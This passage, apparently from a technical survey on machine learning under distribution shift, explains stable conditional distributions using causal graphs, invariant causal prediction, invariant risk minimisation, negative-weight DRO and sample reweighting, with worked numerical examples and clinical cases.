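The rules of *d-separation* determine which paths in a causal graph are active. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that P(Y|Z) is stable if the mechanism for Y is stable and no active path from Z to Y contains an unstable arrow.

Taken literally, this wording misses some changes in the causes of Y. If the distribution of X1 varied in the worked example, P(Y) would vary too, but the test would miss this because there is no path from Z to Y when Z is empty. The proof uses a safer form of the test, which adds a node S with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism can change. P(Y|Z) is then stable if no path between S and Y is active given Z. A distribution that fails this test could still be stable if influences along several paths cancelled exactly, but this can't be relied on.

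In the worked example, S points to X2, which gives the path S → X2 ← Y. This path is inactive as long as X2 is not in Z, so P(Y|X1) passes the test and P(Y|X1,X2) fails.

For the pneumonia case, Subbaswamy and colleagues propose a graph in which asthma affects admission to intensive care, which affects death. The arrow from asthma to intensive care is unstable. If the data don't include intensive care, the path S → intensive care → death is active, and the distribution of death given pneumonia and asthma fails the test. Suppose an asthma patient's risk of death is 5% with intensive care and 20% without. The overall risk for asthma patients is then 6.5% where nine in ten get intensive care, and 18.5% where one in ten does.

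If the data do record intensive care, conditioning on it blocks that path. Conditioning on intensive care also connects S to asthma, since both point into it, but conditioning on asthma blocks any path that continues from there. The distribution of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care therefore passes the test. Patients at triage have not yet received intensive care, so the user has to enter the treatment being considered. For an asthma patient who might be sent home, the model would then give a 20% risk of death.

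This result depends on the graph being right. Doctors probably also send sicker patients to intensive care. If the data do not include severity, conditioning on intensive care activates the path S → intensive care ← severity → death, and the distribution is no longer stable.

### Level 1: choosing inputs

Subbaswamy and colleagues sort stable distributions into three levels by how precisely each can remove an unstable arrow. Level 1 contains the ordinary conditionals P(Y|Z), where the only choice is which inputs to include in Z. These are the easiest to estimate, because any standard model fitted to Y and Z will do. But an input that makes the conditional depend on an unstable arrow must be left out, and all the stable information it carries is lost too.

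We can see the cost by adding a third input to the worked example:

X3 = Y + X2 + m,

where m is standard normal noise, independent of everything else. For instance, X2 could be a dose that doctors choose according to how ill the patient is, and X3 a later reading that depends on both the illness and the dose. The graph is now

X1 → Y → X2 → X3 ← Y,

and the arrow from Y to X2 is still the only unstable one. Conditioning on X3 activates the path S → X2 → X3 ← Y, so X3 has to go as well as X2. The best level 1 predictor is X1 alone, with an MSE of 1.

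Giving X2 no weight is not enough to keep a predictor's error stable. In the training environment, where *a* = 1, least squares on all three inputs gives (X1 + X3)/3. The error of this predictor still grows as *a* moves away from 1, because X3 depends on X2.

### Level 2: a hypothetical intervention

Level 2 uses distributions of the form P(Y|Z, do(W)), where do(W) means that an outside intervention sets the value of W instead of its usual mechanism. This deletes every arrow into W from the graph and the factor for W from the product of mechanisms. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, since the calculation uses the value of W that each patient actually had.

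In the extended example, do(X2) removes the only factor that depends on *a*, which leaves

P(Y|X1, X3, do(X2)) ∝ P(Y|X1) P(X3|Y,X2).

The mean of this distribution is (X1 + X3 − X2)/2. The dose no longer counts as evidence about the illness, but it is still used to interpret the later reading. The table compares the MSEs of the three predictors.

| Predictor | a = −3 | a = −1 | a = 1 (training) | a = 3 |
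|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, (X1 + X3)/3 | 4.78 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Level 1, X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level 2, (X1 + X3 − X2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Level 2 halves the error of level 1 in every environment. Least squares is still better when *a* is between 0.5 and 2.5.

In the lung cancer example, level 1 can use neither chest pain nor aspirin, so it predicts a 10% risk for everyone. The level 2 distribution is proportional to P(cancer) P(pain|cancer, aspirin). For a patient with chest pain, it gives a cancer risk of 57% with aspirin and 31% without. These figures match the actual frequencies in hospitals where doctors prescribe aspirin regardless of smoking. Where only smokers take aspirin, the actual frequencies are 75% and 17%. Level 2 predictions are therefore the same in every hospital, but they may not be well calibrated in a given one.

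Subbaswamy and colleagues turn this idea into a general method, the *surgery estimator*:

1. Draw the causal graph and mark the set M of recorded variables whose mechanisms can change.
2. For each subset Z of the other inputs, write down P(Y|Z, do(M)).
3. Check with a known procedure, the ID algorithm, whether the training distribution determines this quantity. If it does, the quantity is *identifiable*.
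4. Fit the identifiable candidates and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out training data.

The method needs data from only one environment, and any type of model can estimate the individual factors. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every estimator the method returns is stable, and that the method fails only if no stable estimator of this kind exists. In simulations based on the lung cancer graph, the method's error stayed roughly constant as the link between smoking and aspirin changed, while the error of least squares grew quickly. Least squares was more accurate close to the training environments.

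Searching every subset takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, shorten the search by grouping subsets that must have the same worst-case risk. They also question the final step of choosing the candidate with the lowest loss on training data, since it may not have the lowest worst-case risk. Using all the stable information can give a higher worst-case risk than using part of it.

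### Level 3: removing a single arrow

An intervention on a variable deletes all the arrows into it, including the stable ones. Suppose an unrecorded variable affects both Y and X2 in the original worked example, so that the noise terms e and n have a correlation of 0.8:

X1 → Y → X2, with Y ↔ X2.

Only the arrow from Y to X2 is unstable. The intervention do(X2) deletes both that arrow and the double-headed arrow, and the prediction again uses X1 alone, with an MSE of 1.

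Level 3 uses *counterfactuals*, the values that variables would have had for the same case if something had been different. Write X2(Y=0) for the value X2 would have had if Y had been 0 and all the noise had stayed the same. Here

X2(Y=0) = X2 − aY = n.

This removes the unstable arrow but keeps the stable association between n and Y. Given X1 and n, the variance of Y is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so in theory the MSE falls from 1 to 0.36.

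We can't calculate n for a new case, because the formula requires the new environment's value of *a* and Y, which is what we are trying to predict. At *a* = −1, even the best predictor that uses X1 and X2 and knows *a* has an MSE of 0.90, so no method can reach 0.36 with these inputs.

A more practical version removes the effect of a recorded cause. In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) consider a hospital that screens for meningitis. Meningitis can lower blood pressure. Beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for heart disease, also lower it. Smoking raises the risk of both diseases but is not in the data, and prescribing policies vary. As in the lung cancer example, level 1 can use neither the drug nor the blood pressure. Subbaswamy and Saria instead estimate what each patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug, and use that estimate as an input.

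The adjustment requires a record of who took the drug and an equation for blood pressure in which the effects of different causes add up. In the extended worked example, the adjusted reading is X3 − X2 = Y + m. Combining it with X1 gives the level 2 predictor again, so the counterfactual gives no improvement over the intervention here.

Level 3 also allows the user to replace a mechanism instead of deleting it. If W is the variable whose mechanism changes and there are no unrecorded common causes, the user can weight each training row by

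Q(W | direct causes) / P(W | direct causes),

where P is the training mechanism and Q is the replacement, and then fit an ordinary model. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that the level 2 distribution corresponds to a Q that makes all values of W equally likely, whatever its causes. At level 3 they choose Q by a min-max criterion instead. This version doesn't need the outcome of a new case, but the training data must cover every combination of W and its causes that Q makes possible.

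Every stable distribution at one level can also be written in the form used at the next level up, so if no stable distribution exists at level 3, none exists at the lower levels.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the graph may be wrong. A missing arrow can hide an active path, and a reversed arrow can change which variables are safe to condition on. Few people could confidently draw a graph of 50 clinical variables. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this the main limitation of their framework. They suggest learning from the data which graphs are possible, then using a distribution that is stable in all of them. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) develops a method that does not need the full graph in advance.

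This reply only goes so far with data from one environment. In the original worked example, the data would fit three graphs equally well:

- X1 → Y → X2
- X1 ← Y ← X2
- X1 ← Y → X2

All three graphs imply only that X1 and X2 are independent given Y. If the mechanism for X2 can change, P(Y|X1) is stable in the first and last graphs but not in the middle one, and P(Y|X1,X2) is stable only in the middle one. No choice of inputs gives a stable conditional distribution of Y in all three. Data from a second environment would help distinguish the graphs. If the distribution of X2 changed there but the distribution of Y did not, the middle graph would be very unlikely.

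The mechanism for Y may also shift, for example if cancer becomes more common or doctors start to define it differently. No ordinary conditional is then stable, but the surgery estimator can sometimes give a stable prediction by deleting the arrows into Y and using only Y's effects. In the lung cancer example, it would rescale P(pain|cancer, aspirin) so that the probabilities of cancer and no cancer sum to 1. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, this gives 0.6/0.65, or 92%, compared with 57% when the estimator could use the base rate of 10%. The rescaling treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely before the evidence. The prediction may still rank patients usefully, but interpreting it as a probability of cancer requires information about the new base rate.

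Even if the mechanism for Y is fixed, there may be no useful stable set of inputs. The lung cancer example has only the empty set, and some graphs don't have even that. Suppose W affects Y only through Z, an unrecorded variable affects both W and Y, and the mechanism for W can change:

W → Z → Y, with W ↔ Y.

Then P(Y), P(Y|W), P(Y|Z) and P(Y|W,Z) can all shift. But level 2 still offers a stable distribution that we can estimate from training data:

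P(Y|Z, do(W)) = sum over w of P(Y|W=w, Z) P(W=w).

Recording more variables can also help. Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, where the orientation and colouring of the images depend on the hospital department. Including the department as an input makes the diagnosis stable, but this helps little with departments absent from the training data. Stable methods may also discard too much information. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that using the target's effects as inputs, along with its causes, improved predictions in new domains.

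The training data also may not determine the distribution that the higher levels require. In the pneumonia case with unrecorded severity, the data cannot separate the effect of intensive care from the fact that sicker patients receive it, so the level 2 distribution of death given asthma and do(intensive care) is not identifiable. The ID algorithm detects this, and the surgery estimator can then try other sets of inputs or report failure. A randomised experiment could supply the missing information where one is ethical. Even experiments cannot confirm some counterfactual distributions, and Subbaswamy and colleagues leave open the problem of finding an algorithm that always detects a stable level 3 distribution when one exists.

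## Learning a stable conditional distribution from data

Without a reliable causal graph, a user can still compare training data from several environments to see which conditional distributions differ between them. Most methods in this section do this. Sample reweighting needs data from only one environment, but it assumes that P(Y|X) never changes.

### Testing every subset of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced the standard method, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP):

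1. For each subset Z of the inputs, test whether Y depends on Z in the same way in every environment. In a linear model, this means the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject at significance level α.
3. Return the inputs that belong to all the subsets kept.

A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between each environment and the rest. In yeast data, for example, the activity of gene YMR321C varies more in cells where researchers have knocked out some other gene than in unmodified cells, so the test rejects the empty set. When the regression includes the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the test finds no significant difference, so the subset containing that gene passes.

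Let Z\* be a subset for which the tested hypothesis is true. The direct causes of Y are such a subset if no environment interferes with Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. The test wrongly rejects Z\* with probability at most α. Whenever it keeps Z\*, the inputs common to all the kept subsets must lie inside Z\*. Therefore

P(every returned input belongs to Z\*) ≥ 1 − α.

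ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets tested, because its guarantee depends only on the test of Z\*. But the guarantee covers only false inclusions, and ICP may miss true causes. With a single environment, the empty set always satisfies the hypothesis, so ICP normally selects no variables.

The worked example shows how much the result depends on what differs between the environments. The table assumes two environments and enough data to detect any difference.

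| What differs | Subsets that pass | ICP returns | Best-predicting subset that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is 0.5 or 1.5 | empty set, {X1} | nothing | {X1} |
| Variance of X1 is 1 or 4, with *a* = 1 | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 | {X1, X2} |
| Both | {X1} | X1 | {X1} |

In the first row, the regression on both inputs fails because the coefficient of X1 is 0.80 in one environment and 0.31 in the other. The regression on X2 alone also fails, with coefficients of 0.67 and 0.55. But the distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the empty set passes and ICP can't identify any cause. Changing an effect of Y can rule it out as a cause, but doesn't help identify the actual causes.

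Peters and colleagues prove that in linear Gaussian models ICP can identify every direct cause if, for instance, each input is the only target of an intervention in some environment, and that intervention changes the input's mean or variance. Two environments can also be enough if the second randomly rescales the noise of all the inputs.

### Finding causes or predicting well

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* uses similar tests for a different purpose. Among the subsets that pass, its search keeps the one that predicts best. In the first row of the table, it returns X1, where ICP returns nothing. In the second row, it returns both inputs, which predict better than X1 alone if *a* stays at 1 but much worse if *a* later falls to −1. Nothing in either training environment indicated that *a* could change.

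When data are scarce, the stability test is weak and accepts some unstable subsets. ICP intersects the accepted subsets, so extra ones can only shrink its output and make it more cautious. Searching the accepted subsets for the best predictor may well select an unstable one, since unstable inputs often predict well in the training data. Failing to reject stability therefore supports the selected predictor much less than it supports ICP's guarantee.

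The user also has to define the environments. Merging small environments gives the tests more data but may hide the differences the tests rely on. Peters and colleagues allow a user with a single dataset to split it by a variable that Y does not affect, such as year of admission. Splitting by Y or one of its effects would invalidate the guarantee, because selecting on either can change the distribution of Y given its causes.

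### The cost of the search

With p = 25 inputs, there are about 34 million subsets. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that ICP and a related method took more than half an hour at this size. A user who assumes at most three causes needs to test only 2,626 subsets. The user can also screen the inputs first with a sparse regression. If the screening keeps all the causes with probability at least 1 − α, ICP's guarantee falls only from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

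Gu, Fang and co-workers proved in 2025 that deciding whether two environments share a non-trivial invariant solution is NP-hard, even for linear models. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, though fast methods may still exist under extra assumptions.

### Equalising the best predictor or the risk

Subset search is also of little use for images, where no fixed set of pixels is stable. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and co-workers proposed in 2019, instead learns a representation Φ(X), meaning a set of features computed from the inputs, together with a predictor w that uses those features. It solves

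min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w(Φ(X))),

subject to the condition that, in every environment, no other predictor based on Φ has a lower risk than w. *Risk extrapolation* drops this condition and penalises differences in risk. As Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) summarise the contrast in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, IRM makes the same predictor optimal everywhere, while risk extrapolation makes the risks similar.

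The IRM condition contains a separate optimisation for each environment, which is impractical for a neural network. The usual implementation trains a single function f and checks only whether multiplying its output by a constant c would help:

Σ_e { R_e(f) + λ · [slope of R_e(c·f) at c = 1]² }.

For squared error, the slope is zero when E_e[f(X)(Y − f(X))] = 0. The usual objective for risk extrapolation is

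Σ_e R_e(f) + λ · (variance of the risks R_e(f) across environments).

In the worked example, a predictor that uses only X1 makes both penalties zero, but other predictors also do so when there are only two environments. The table gives MSEs for training at *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 1.5, weighted equally.

| Predictor | a = 0.5 | a = 1.5 | a = −1 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Least squares, 0.6X1 + 0.4X2 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 2.76 |
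| −0.143X1 + 0.571X2 (zero IRM penalty) | 1.57 | 0.43 | 5.73 |
| 0.857X1 + 0.571X2 (equal risks) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 3.31 |

Risk extrapolation with a large λ selects the last predictor because it has the lowest risk of all linear predictors whose risks are equal across environments. X1 alone and the third predictor tie under IRM because both have an average risk of 1. If the environment with *a* = 1.5 gets slightly more weight, IRM selects the third predictor, which does worse than least squares at *a* = −1.

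The full IRM condition does not exclude the third predictor either. All variables here are Gaussian, and the average outcome at each predicted value equals that value in both environments; only the spread around it differs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Distributional Stability among Sub-populations*, distinguish two definitions of invariance in the literature, one requiring the same conditional mean and the other the same conditional distribution. IRM with squared error tests only the mean. A test that also compared error variances would reject this predictor.

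### When more environments help

A third value of *a* solves the problem in this example. For the predictor b1X1 + b2X2, the IRM slope is zero when

2b2²a² + 2b2(b1 − 1)a + b1² − b1 + b2² = 0.

If b2 is not zero, this quadratic equation has at most two roots, so it can't hold at three values of *a*. With three environments, b2 must be zero and b1 must be 0 or 1. Of these, b1 = 1 has the lower risk. The MSE is also a quadratic in *a*, with leading coefficient 2b2², so b2 must be zero if the risks are equal in three environments.

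Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski gave a general version of this failure in 2020. In their model, the outcome is binary, the stable and unstable features are Gaussian given the outcome, and the means of the unstable features vary between environments. If there are no more environments than unstable dimensions, a linear representation that uses unstable features can satisfy the IRM condition and have a lower training risk than the best stable predictor. With more environments, linear IRM recovers the stable predictor, as long as the environments' means are not specially arranged. They also showed that with non-linear features, a predictor can have an IRM penalty close to zero and agree with the stable predictor on almost all the training data, but still behave like ERM in a sufficiently different environment.

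With the practical penalty, more environments may not help at all, as Kamath and co-workers showed in 2021 for problems with two binary inputs. Suppose Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input B1 has the wrong sign in 10% of cases in every environment. The input B2 has the wrong sign in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. The stable predictor is 0.8B1, with an MSE of 0.36. But 0.625B1 + 0.331B2 also has an IRM penalty of zero, for any error rate of B2. Its MSE is 0.30 and 0.33 in the two training environments, so it has a lower IRM objective than the stable predictor. In an environment where B2 is wrong in 70% of cases, this predictor has an MSE of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for least squares.

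This failure comes from the penalty, which checks only whether rescaling would help. When both inputs are +1, the average outcome is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. This difference violates the full IRM condition, but detecting it requires enough data. Kamath and co-workers also found that IRM is very sensitive to sampling error.

Replies to these results restrict the problem or add information. Ahuja and co-workers compared the sample sizes that ERM and IRM need. They found little difference under covariate shift, but in some problems with confounding, or with inputs that include effects of the outcome, IRM approaches the stable solution and ERM does not. Chen, Rosenfeld and co-workers proposed matching the distributions of features across environments. In a Gaussian model of the same kind, the number of environments their algorithm needs grows only logarithmically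 with the number of unstable dimensions. IRM can still fail in the two-environment example above.

Liu and colleagues object more broadly that strict invariance refers to all possible environments, and nobody has data from all of them. They propose measuring the degree of invariance by the largest KL divergence between P(Y|X) in the population and in any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share α of it. I doubt that this definition, taken literally, can rank sets of inputs. For a continuous outcome with noise, a subpopulation could consist of the share α of cases with the highest outcomes at each value of the inputs. The divergence is then log(1/α), the largest value possible, whichever inputs the model uses. As in joint DRO, a useful measure has to limit selection by outcome.

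### Negative weights on environments

Wang and colleagues avoid the subset search with a modified group DRO. Their method, negative-weight DRO or NegDRO, fits a linear predictor with coefficients b by solving

min over b of max over q of Σ_e q_e R_e(b),

where the weights q_e sum to 1 and each is at least −γ. At γ = 0 this is ordinary group DRO. For positive γ, the adversary gives weight −γ to every environment except the one with the highest risk. With two environments and γ = 2, the weights are 3 and −2. The predictor that group DRO chose in the worked example, 0.8X1 + 0.4X2, has risks of 0.80 and 0.48, so its score is 3 × 0.80 − 2 × 0.48 = 1.44. X1 alone scores 1.

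The method now penalizes a predictor for having a low risk in one environment unless its risks in the others are equally low. As γ grows, the method approaches the lowest-risk predictor among those with the same risk in every environment. A min-max variant of risk extrapolation already had this objective. Wang and colleagues add conditions under which it yields the causal coefficients and prove that an ordinary gradient method can find them.

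Wang and colleagues assume a linear structural model without loops, whose coefficients are the same in every environment. Environments may differ only through disturbances added to the inputs. These disturbances can't act directly on Y and must be uncorrelated with the noise that all environments share. The two-environment example breaks the assumption of equal coefficients because it changes the coefficient *a*, and the limit there is again 0.857X1 + 0.571X2.

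The environments must also differ enough. For some two separate groups of environments, a weighted average of the disturbances' second moments in one group must be larger in every direction than a weighted average in the other. Suppose that *a* stays at 1 and the noise in X1 and X2 has variance v, with v = 1 in one environment and v = 4 in the other. Then

MSE = v[(1 − b1 − b2)² + b2²] + (1 − b2)².

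The two risks are equal only if the expression in square brackets is zero, which gives b1 = 1 and b2 = 0. The same argument works for any number of inputs. Let β be the causal coefficients, and let D and D′ be the two weighted averages of the disturbances. In the difference between the corresponding average risks, the shared terms cancel and leave

(b − β)ᵀGᵀ(D − D′)G(b − β),

where G is an invertible matrix that depends on the structural model. If D is larger than D′ in every direction, this is positive unless b = β. So two environments can be enough, however many inputs there are.

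Adding environments doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. With three inputs and three environments, each disturbing a different input with variance 1, no weighted average exceeds another in every direction, and several predictors have equal risk across the environments. Adding an undisturbed environment satisfies the condition, because the average of the other three exceeds the undisturbed one in every direction. Wang and colleagues prove that when each environment disturbs at most one input, the condition is also necessary for β to be the only equal-risk predictor.

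Negative weights make the objective non-convex, so gradient descent could normally stop at a poor solution. But under these conditions, every point where it can stop approaches β as γ grows, and the error in the exact optimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/(1 + γm) for m environments. The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs. This is consistent with the hardness result because the assumptions exclude the hardest cases.

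*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives a related condition that allows more general differences between environments. The condition is that the mean of Y given its causes is the same in every environment, and so is the expected product of each input with the causal predictor's error. β is then a stationary point of the difference in risk. The worked example fails the second part of the condition because the expected product of X2 and e is *a*, which changes between the environments. This explains why equal risks did not lead to X1 alone.

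NegDRO also allows hidden variables that affect both Y and its causes. In that case β still describes the causal effects and gives equal risks, but it need not be the best predictor from those causes or correspond to a stable conditional distribution.

### Reweighting until the inputs are independent

The methods above all need environment labels or some other source of variation. Kuang and co-workers, and later several other groups, developed a method that works on a single dataset without environment labels. It gives each training row a weight that depends only on the row's inputs, chosen so that the inputs become statistically independent of one another, and then fits a weighted regression. Unlike the classic weights for covariate shift, these weights do not require inputs from the target distribution.

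A small example shows why this can help. Let U be standard normal, and let

Y = U + (U² − 1) + e,  V = k(U² − 1) + m,

where e and m are independent standard normal noise and k varies by environment. Given U, the input V carries no further information about Y, so P(Y|U,V) never changes. But a linear model cannot represent U², and at k = 1 it uses V as a substitute.

| Predictor | k = 1 (training) | k = 0 | k = −1 |
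|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, U + 0.67V | 1.67 | 3.44 | 7 |
| Reweighted least squares, U | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| True conditional mean, U + U² − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once the weights make U and V independent, V is unrelated to the part the model misses, so V's coefficient becomes zero. Reweighting therefore protects a misspecified model from covariate shift. Like covariate-only DRO, it is unnecessary if the model can represent the true conditional mean and data are plentiful.

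Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, interpret the method as a way of selecting inputs. They define the *minimal stable variable set* as the smallest set Z for which E[Y|Z] = E[Y|X] in the training distribution. This set is unique if every combination of input values has positive density. It only has to determine the mean of Y, so it excludes inputs that affect only the noise.

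Xu and colleagues prove that, with infinite data and exact independence, every input outside this set gets a coefficient of zero. For each input in the set, they prove only that some choice of weights gives a non-zero coefficient, so a particular choice may miss it. If Y depended only on U², for instance, any weights symmetric around zero would give U a coefficient of zero. In their simulations, five of the ten inputs mattered, and the two reweighting methods identified them more reliably than ordinary selection methods, including the lasso and random forests.

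The two methods choose their weights differently. *Decorrelated weighting regression* (DWR) minimises the sum of squared weighted covariances between pairs of inputs, so it removes only linear relations. *Sample reweighted decorrelation* (SRDO) shuffles each input separately to create an artificial dataset with independent inputs. It then trains a classifier to distinguish this dataset from the real one and converts its output into the weights

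P(X1)P(X2)…P(Xp) / P(X1, X2, …, Xp).

When the outcome was a complicated non-linear function of the inputs and the misleading correlations were strong, DWR failed to find the right inputs, while SRDO did much better.

Both need a great deal of data. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* that finite samples almost never allow exact independence, so unstable inputs keep some influence. The weights also reduce the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted rows that would give similar precision. For two jointly normal inputs with a correlation of 0.4, SRDO's ideal weights reduce the effective sample size to about 71% of the number of rows. At a correlation of 0.5 or more, these weights have infinite variance.

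Yu and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the number of inputs used, which can remove unstable inputs even if they are weakly correlated with the stable ones. Their linear version alternates between selecting inputs and reweighting samples. If two inputs seem likely to be stable, it puts less weight on removing the correlation between them, which preserves more of the effective sample.

None of this helps with conditional shift. In the original worked example, the minimal stable variable set at *a* = 1 contains X2 as well as X1. The weights depend only on the inputs, so they don't change the mean of Y given both inputs. With exact weights, the method therefore returns the ordinary least-squares predictor, as covariate-only DRO did. Yang and colleagues also create artificial environments by reweighting a single dataset, but they try to recover the causal predictor, which requires further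 assumptions about how Y is generated.

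## When the min-max predictor is the stable predictor

In the worked example, the stable predictor X1 has the lowest worst-case risk for some ranges of *a* but not for others. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* proves a theorem that explains when this happens. Let X_S be a set of inputs for which P(Y|X_S) is stable, let X_N be the remaining inputs, and let

f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

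be the stable predictor. Suppose the uncertainty set U contains every distribution that has this same P(Y|X_S). Then, under squared loss, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk over U than f_S.

### The proof

Take any distribution Q in U and any rival predictor f.

1. Build a *companion* distribution Q°. Draw X_S and Y together from Q, then draw X_N separately from its own distribution under Q, so that X_N is independent of both.
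2. Q° belongs to U, because X_S and Y have the same joint distribution as before and therefore the same P(Y|X_S).
3. The stable predictor uses only X_S, so its risk depends only on the joint distribution of X_S and Y. It has the same risk under Q and Q°.
4. Under Q°, X_N carries no information about Y, so E[Y|X] = E[Y|X_S] = f_S. The conditional mean minimises squared error, so f can't have a lower risk than f_S under Q°.

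Together, these steps give

R_Q(f_S) = R_Q°(f_S) ≤ R_Q°(f) ≤ sup over U of R(f).

This holds for every Q in U, so the worst-case risk of f_S is at most that of f.

In the worked example, the environment with *a* = 0 serves as the companion for all the others. X2 has a variance of 1 there, whereas the recipe above would give it a variance of 2a² + 1, but the proof only requires X2 to be independent of X1 and Y. The predictor that uses X1 alone has an MSE of 1 at every *a*. At *a* = 0, X2 is pure noise, so every other predictor has an MSE above 1. The predictor that uses X1 alone is therefore the only min-max predictor for any range of *a* that contains zero.

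### The price of including zero

The range only has to touch zero, however useful X2 is elsewhere. Suppose *a* lies between 0 and 2.

| a | MSE of X1 alone | MSE of 0.8X1 + 0.2X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 |

Choosing X1 by the min-max criterion avoids an increase of 0.08 at one end of the range but gives up a reduction of 0.56 at the other. A user who thinks *a* = 0 is possible but unlikely may reasonably prefer the second predictor.

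The stable predictor can also have the lower *average* risk if environments vary enough. If *a* has mean 1 and variance V in new environments, least squares fitted at *a* = 1 has an average MSE of 0.5 + V/2, so X1 alone is better on average when V exceeds 1. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* proves that, for systems of this kind, least squares on the pooled training data never has a lower average error than the stable predictor if the coefficients of the training and test environments are independent draws with mean zero. It proves the same for a nonzero mean if the variance is large enough.

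Even when X1 beats pooled least squares, another predictor can do better on average. At V = 1, the predictor 0.75X1 + 0.25X2 has an average MSE of 0.75, compared with 1 for both X1 and least squares. Finding it requires some knowledge of how *a* varies. Subbaswamy and colleagues also describe a trade-off between stability and average performance, and argue that stability matters more when large shifts are a serious concern.

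### Ranges that exclude zero

If every possible *a* is at least some positive number l, X2 always carries some information about Y. The best predictor at *a* = l is

(X1 + l·X2)/(1 + l²),

with an MSE of 1/(1 + l²) there. Its MSE is no higher anywhere between l and l + 1/l. It is therefore the min-max predictor for any range that starts at l and ends by l + 1/l, including the range from 0.5 to 1.5 that the section on known groups considered.

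| Range of a | Min-max predictor | Worst-case MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.5X1 + 0.5X2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.8X1 + 0.4X2 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 to 10.1 | 0.990X1 + 0.099X2 | 0.99 |
| 0 to any upper limit | X1 | 1 |

So the min-max predictor approaches the stable one gradually as the lower end of the range approaches zero.

X1 alone is also the min-max choice among linear predictors when the range of *a* is unbounded, because any linear predictor that gives X2 a non-zero coefficient has an MSE that grows with the square of *a*. A non-linear predictor can avoid this growth by using only the sign of X2. If *a* can be any number from 0.5 upwards, adding 0.326 to X1 when X2 is positive and subtracting 0.326 when it is negative gives an MSE of at most 0.894.

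This stops working if *a* can take arbitrarily large positive and negative values. An adversary can then choose the sign of *a* at random and spread its size over many orders of magnitude, which makes X2 almost useless as evidence about Y. The predictor that uses only X1 is min-max among all predictors in this case, even if the range of *a* excludes values near zero.

### Testing the premises

The argument has four premises:

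1. For every distribution in U, U also contains a companion.
2. P(Y|X_S) is the same throughout U.
3. The loss is squared error.
4. The worst-case risk of f_S is finite.

The theorem guarantees that U contains the companion by making U very large, but a user may have good reason to choose a smaller set. For example, if U contains only the environments of the worked example within a KL divergence r of training, *a* can differ from 1 by at most √r, so U lacks the companion whenever r is below 1. In practice, the question is whether the unstable inputs could become completely uninformative in some future environment. This is plausible for a billing code that another hospital uses differently, but less so for a blood test that measures a direct product of the disease.

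This premise also helps choose between stable distributions. In the worked example, P(Y) is also stable, and its predictor is always 0. Its companion would need X1 to be independent of Y, which never happens when Y = X1 + e. So the theorem applies to the predictor based on X1 but not to the constant predictor.

Least squares was the min-max choice for the KL ball of radius 4. That ball contains *a* = 0, but it fails the stability premise because it also contains distributions in which P(Y|X1) has changed.

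A wrong assumption about which mechanism is stable can lead to large errors. Suppose *a* stays at 1 but the outcome equation changes from Y = X1 + e to Y = −X1 + e. The MSE of the predictor that uses X1 alone rises from 1 to 5, while that of least squares rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Training data can be used to check whether P(Y|X_S) is the same across the training environments, but *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* stresses that they can't be used to test whether it will be the same in the target.

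**Squared loss.** The proof works for other losses if f_S is replaced by the best prediction given X_S, such as the median for absolute error. For squared error, only the conditional mean given X_S needs to be stable, because the proof doesn't use the rest of the conditional distribution.

Replacing risk with regret makes a bigger difference. Over the range from 0 to 2, the largest regret is 0.8 for X1 alone and 0.24 for 0.8X1 + 0.2X2. The companion argument doesn't help here, because the stable predictor has no regret under the companion but may have large regret elsewhere.

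The theorem is useful only if some predictor has finite worst-case risk. If the noise grows with the inputs, as in Y = X1 + X1·e, an adversary that can choose any distribution of X1 can make every predictor's risk arbitrarily large. All predictors then have the same infinite worst-case risk, so the theorem is true but useless for choosing between them. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* avoids this in its linear version by assuming that the noise has a fixed variance and is independent of X_S.

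Ties also occur when the worst case is finite. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, and the probability of yes given X_S ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. The adversary can concentrate on inputs where the probability is 0.5, which gives f_S a worst-case risk of 0.25. A predictor that always predicts 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 everywhere, so it is also a min-max solution. But where the probability is 0.1, the risk of f_S is 0.09. Under the theorem, the stable predictor is a min-max solution but not necessarily the only one, so the user sometimes needs another reason to prefer it.

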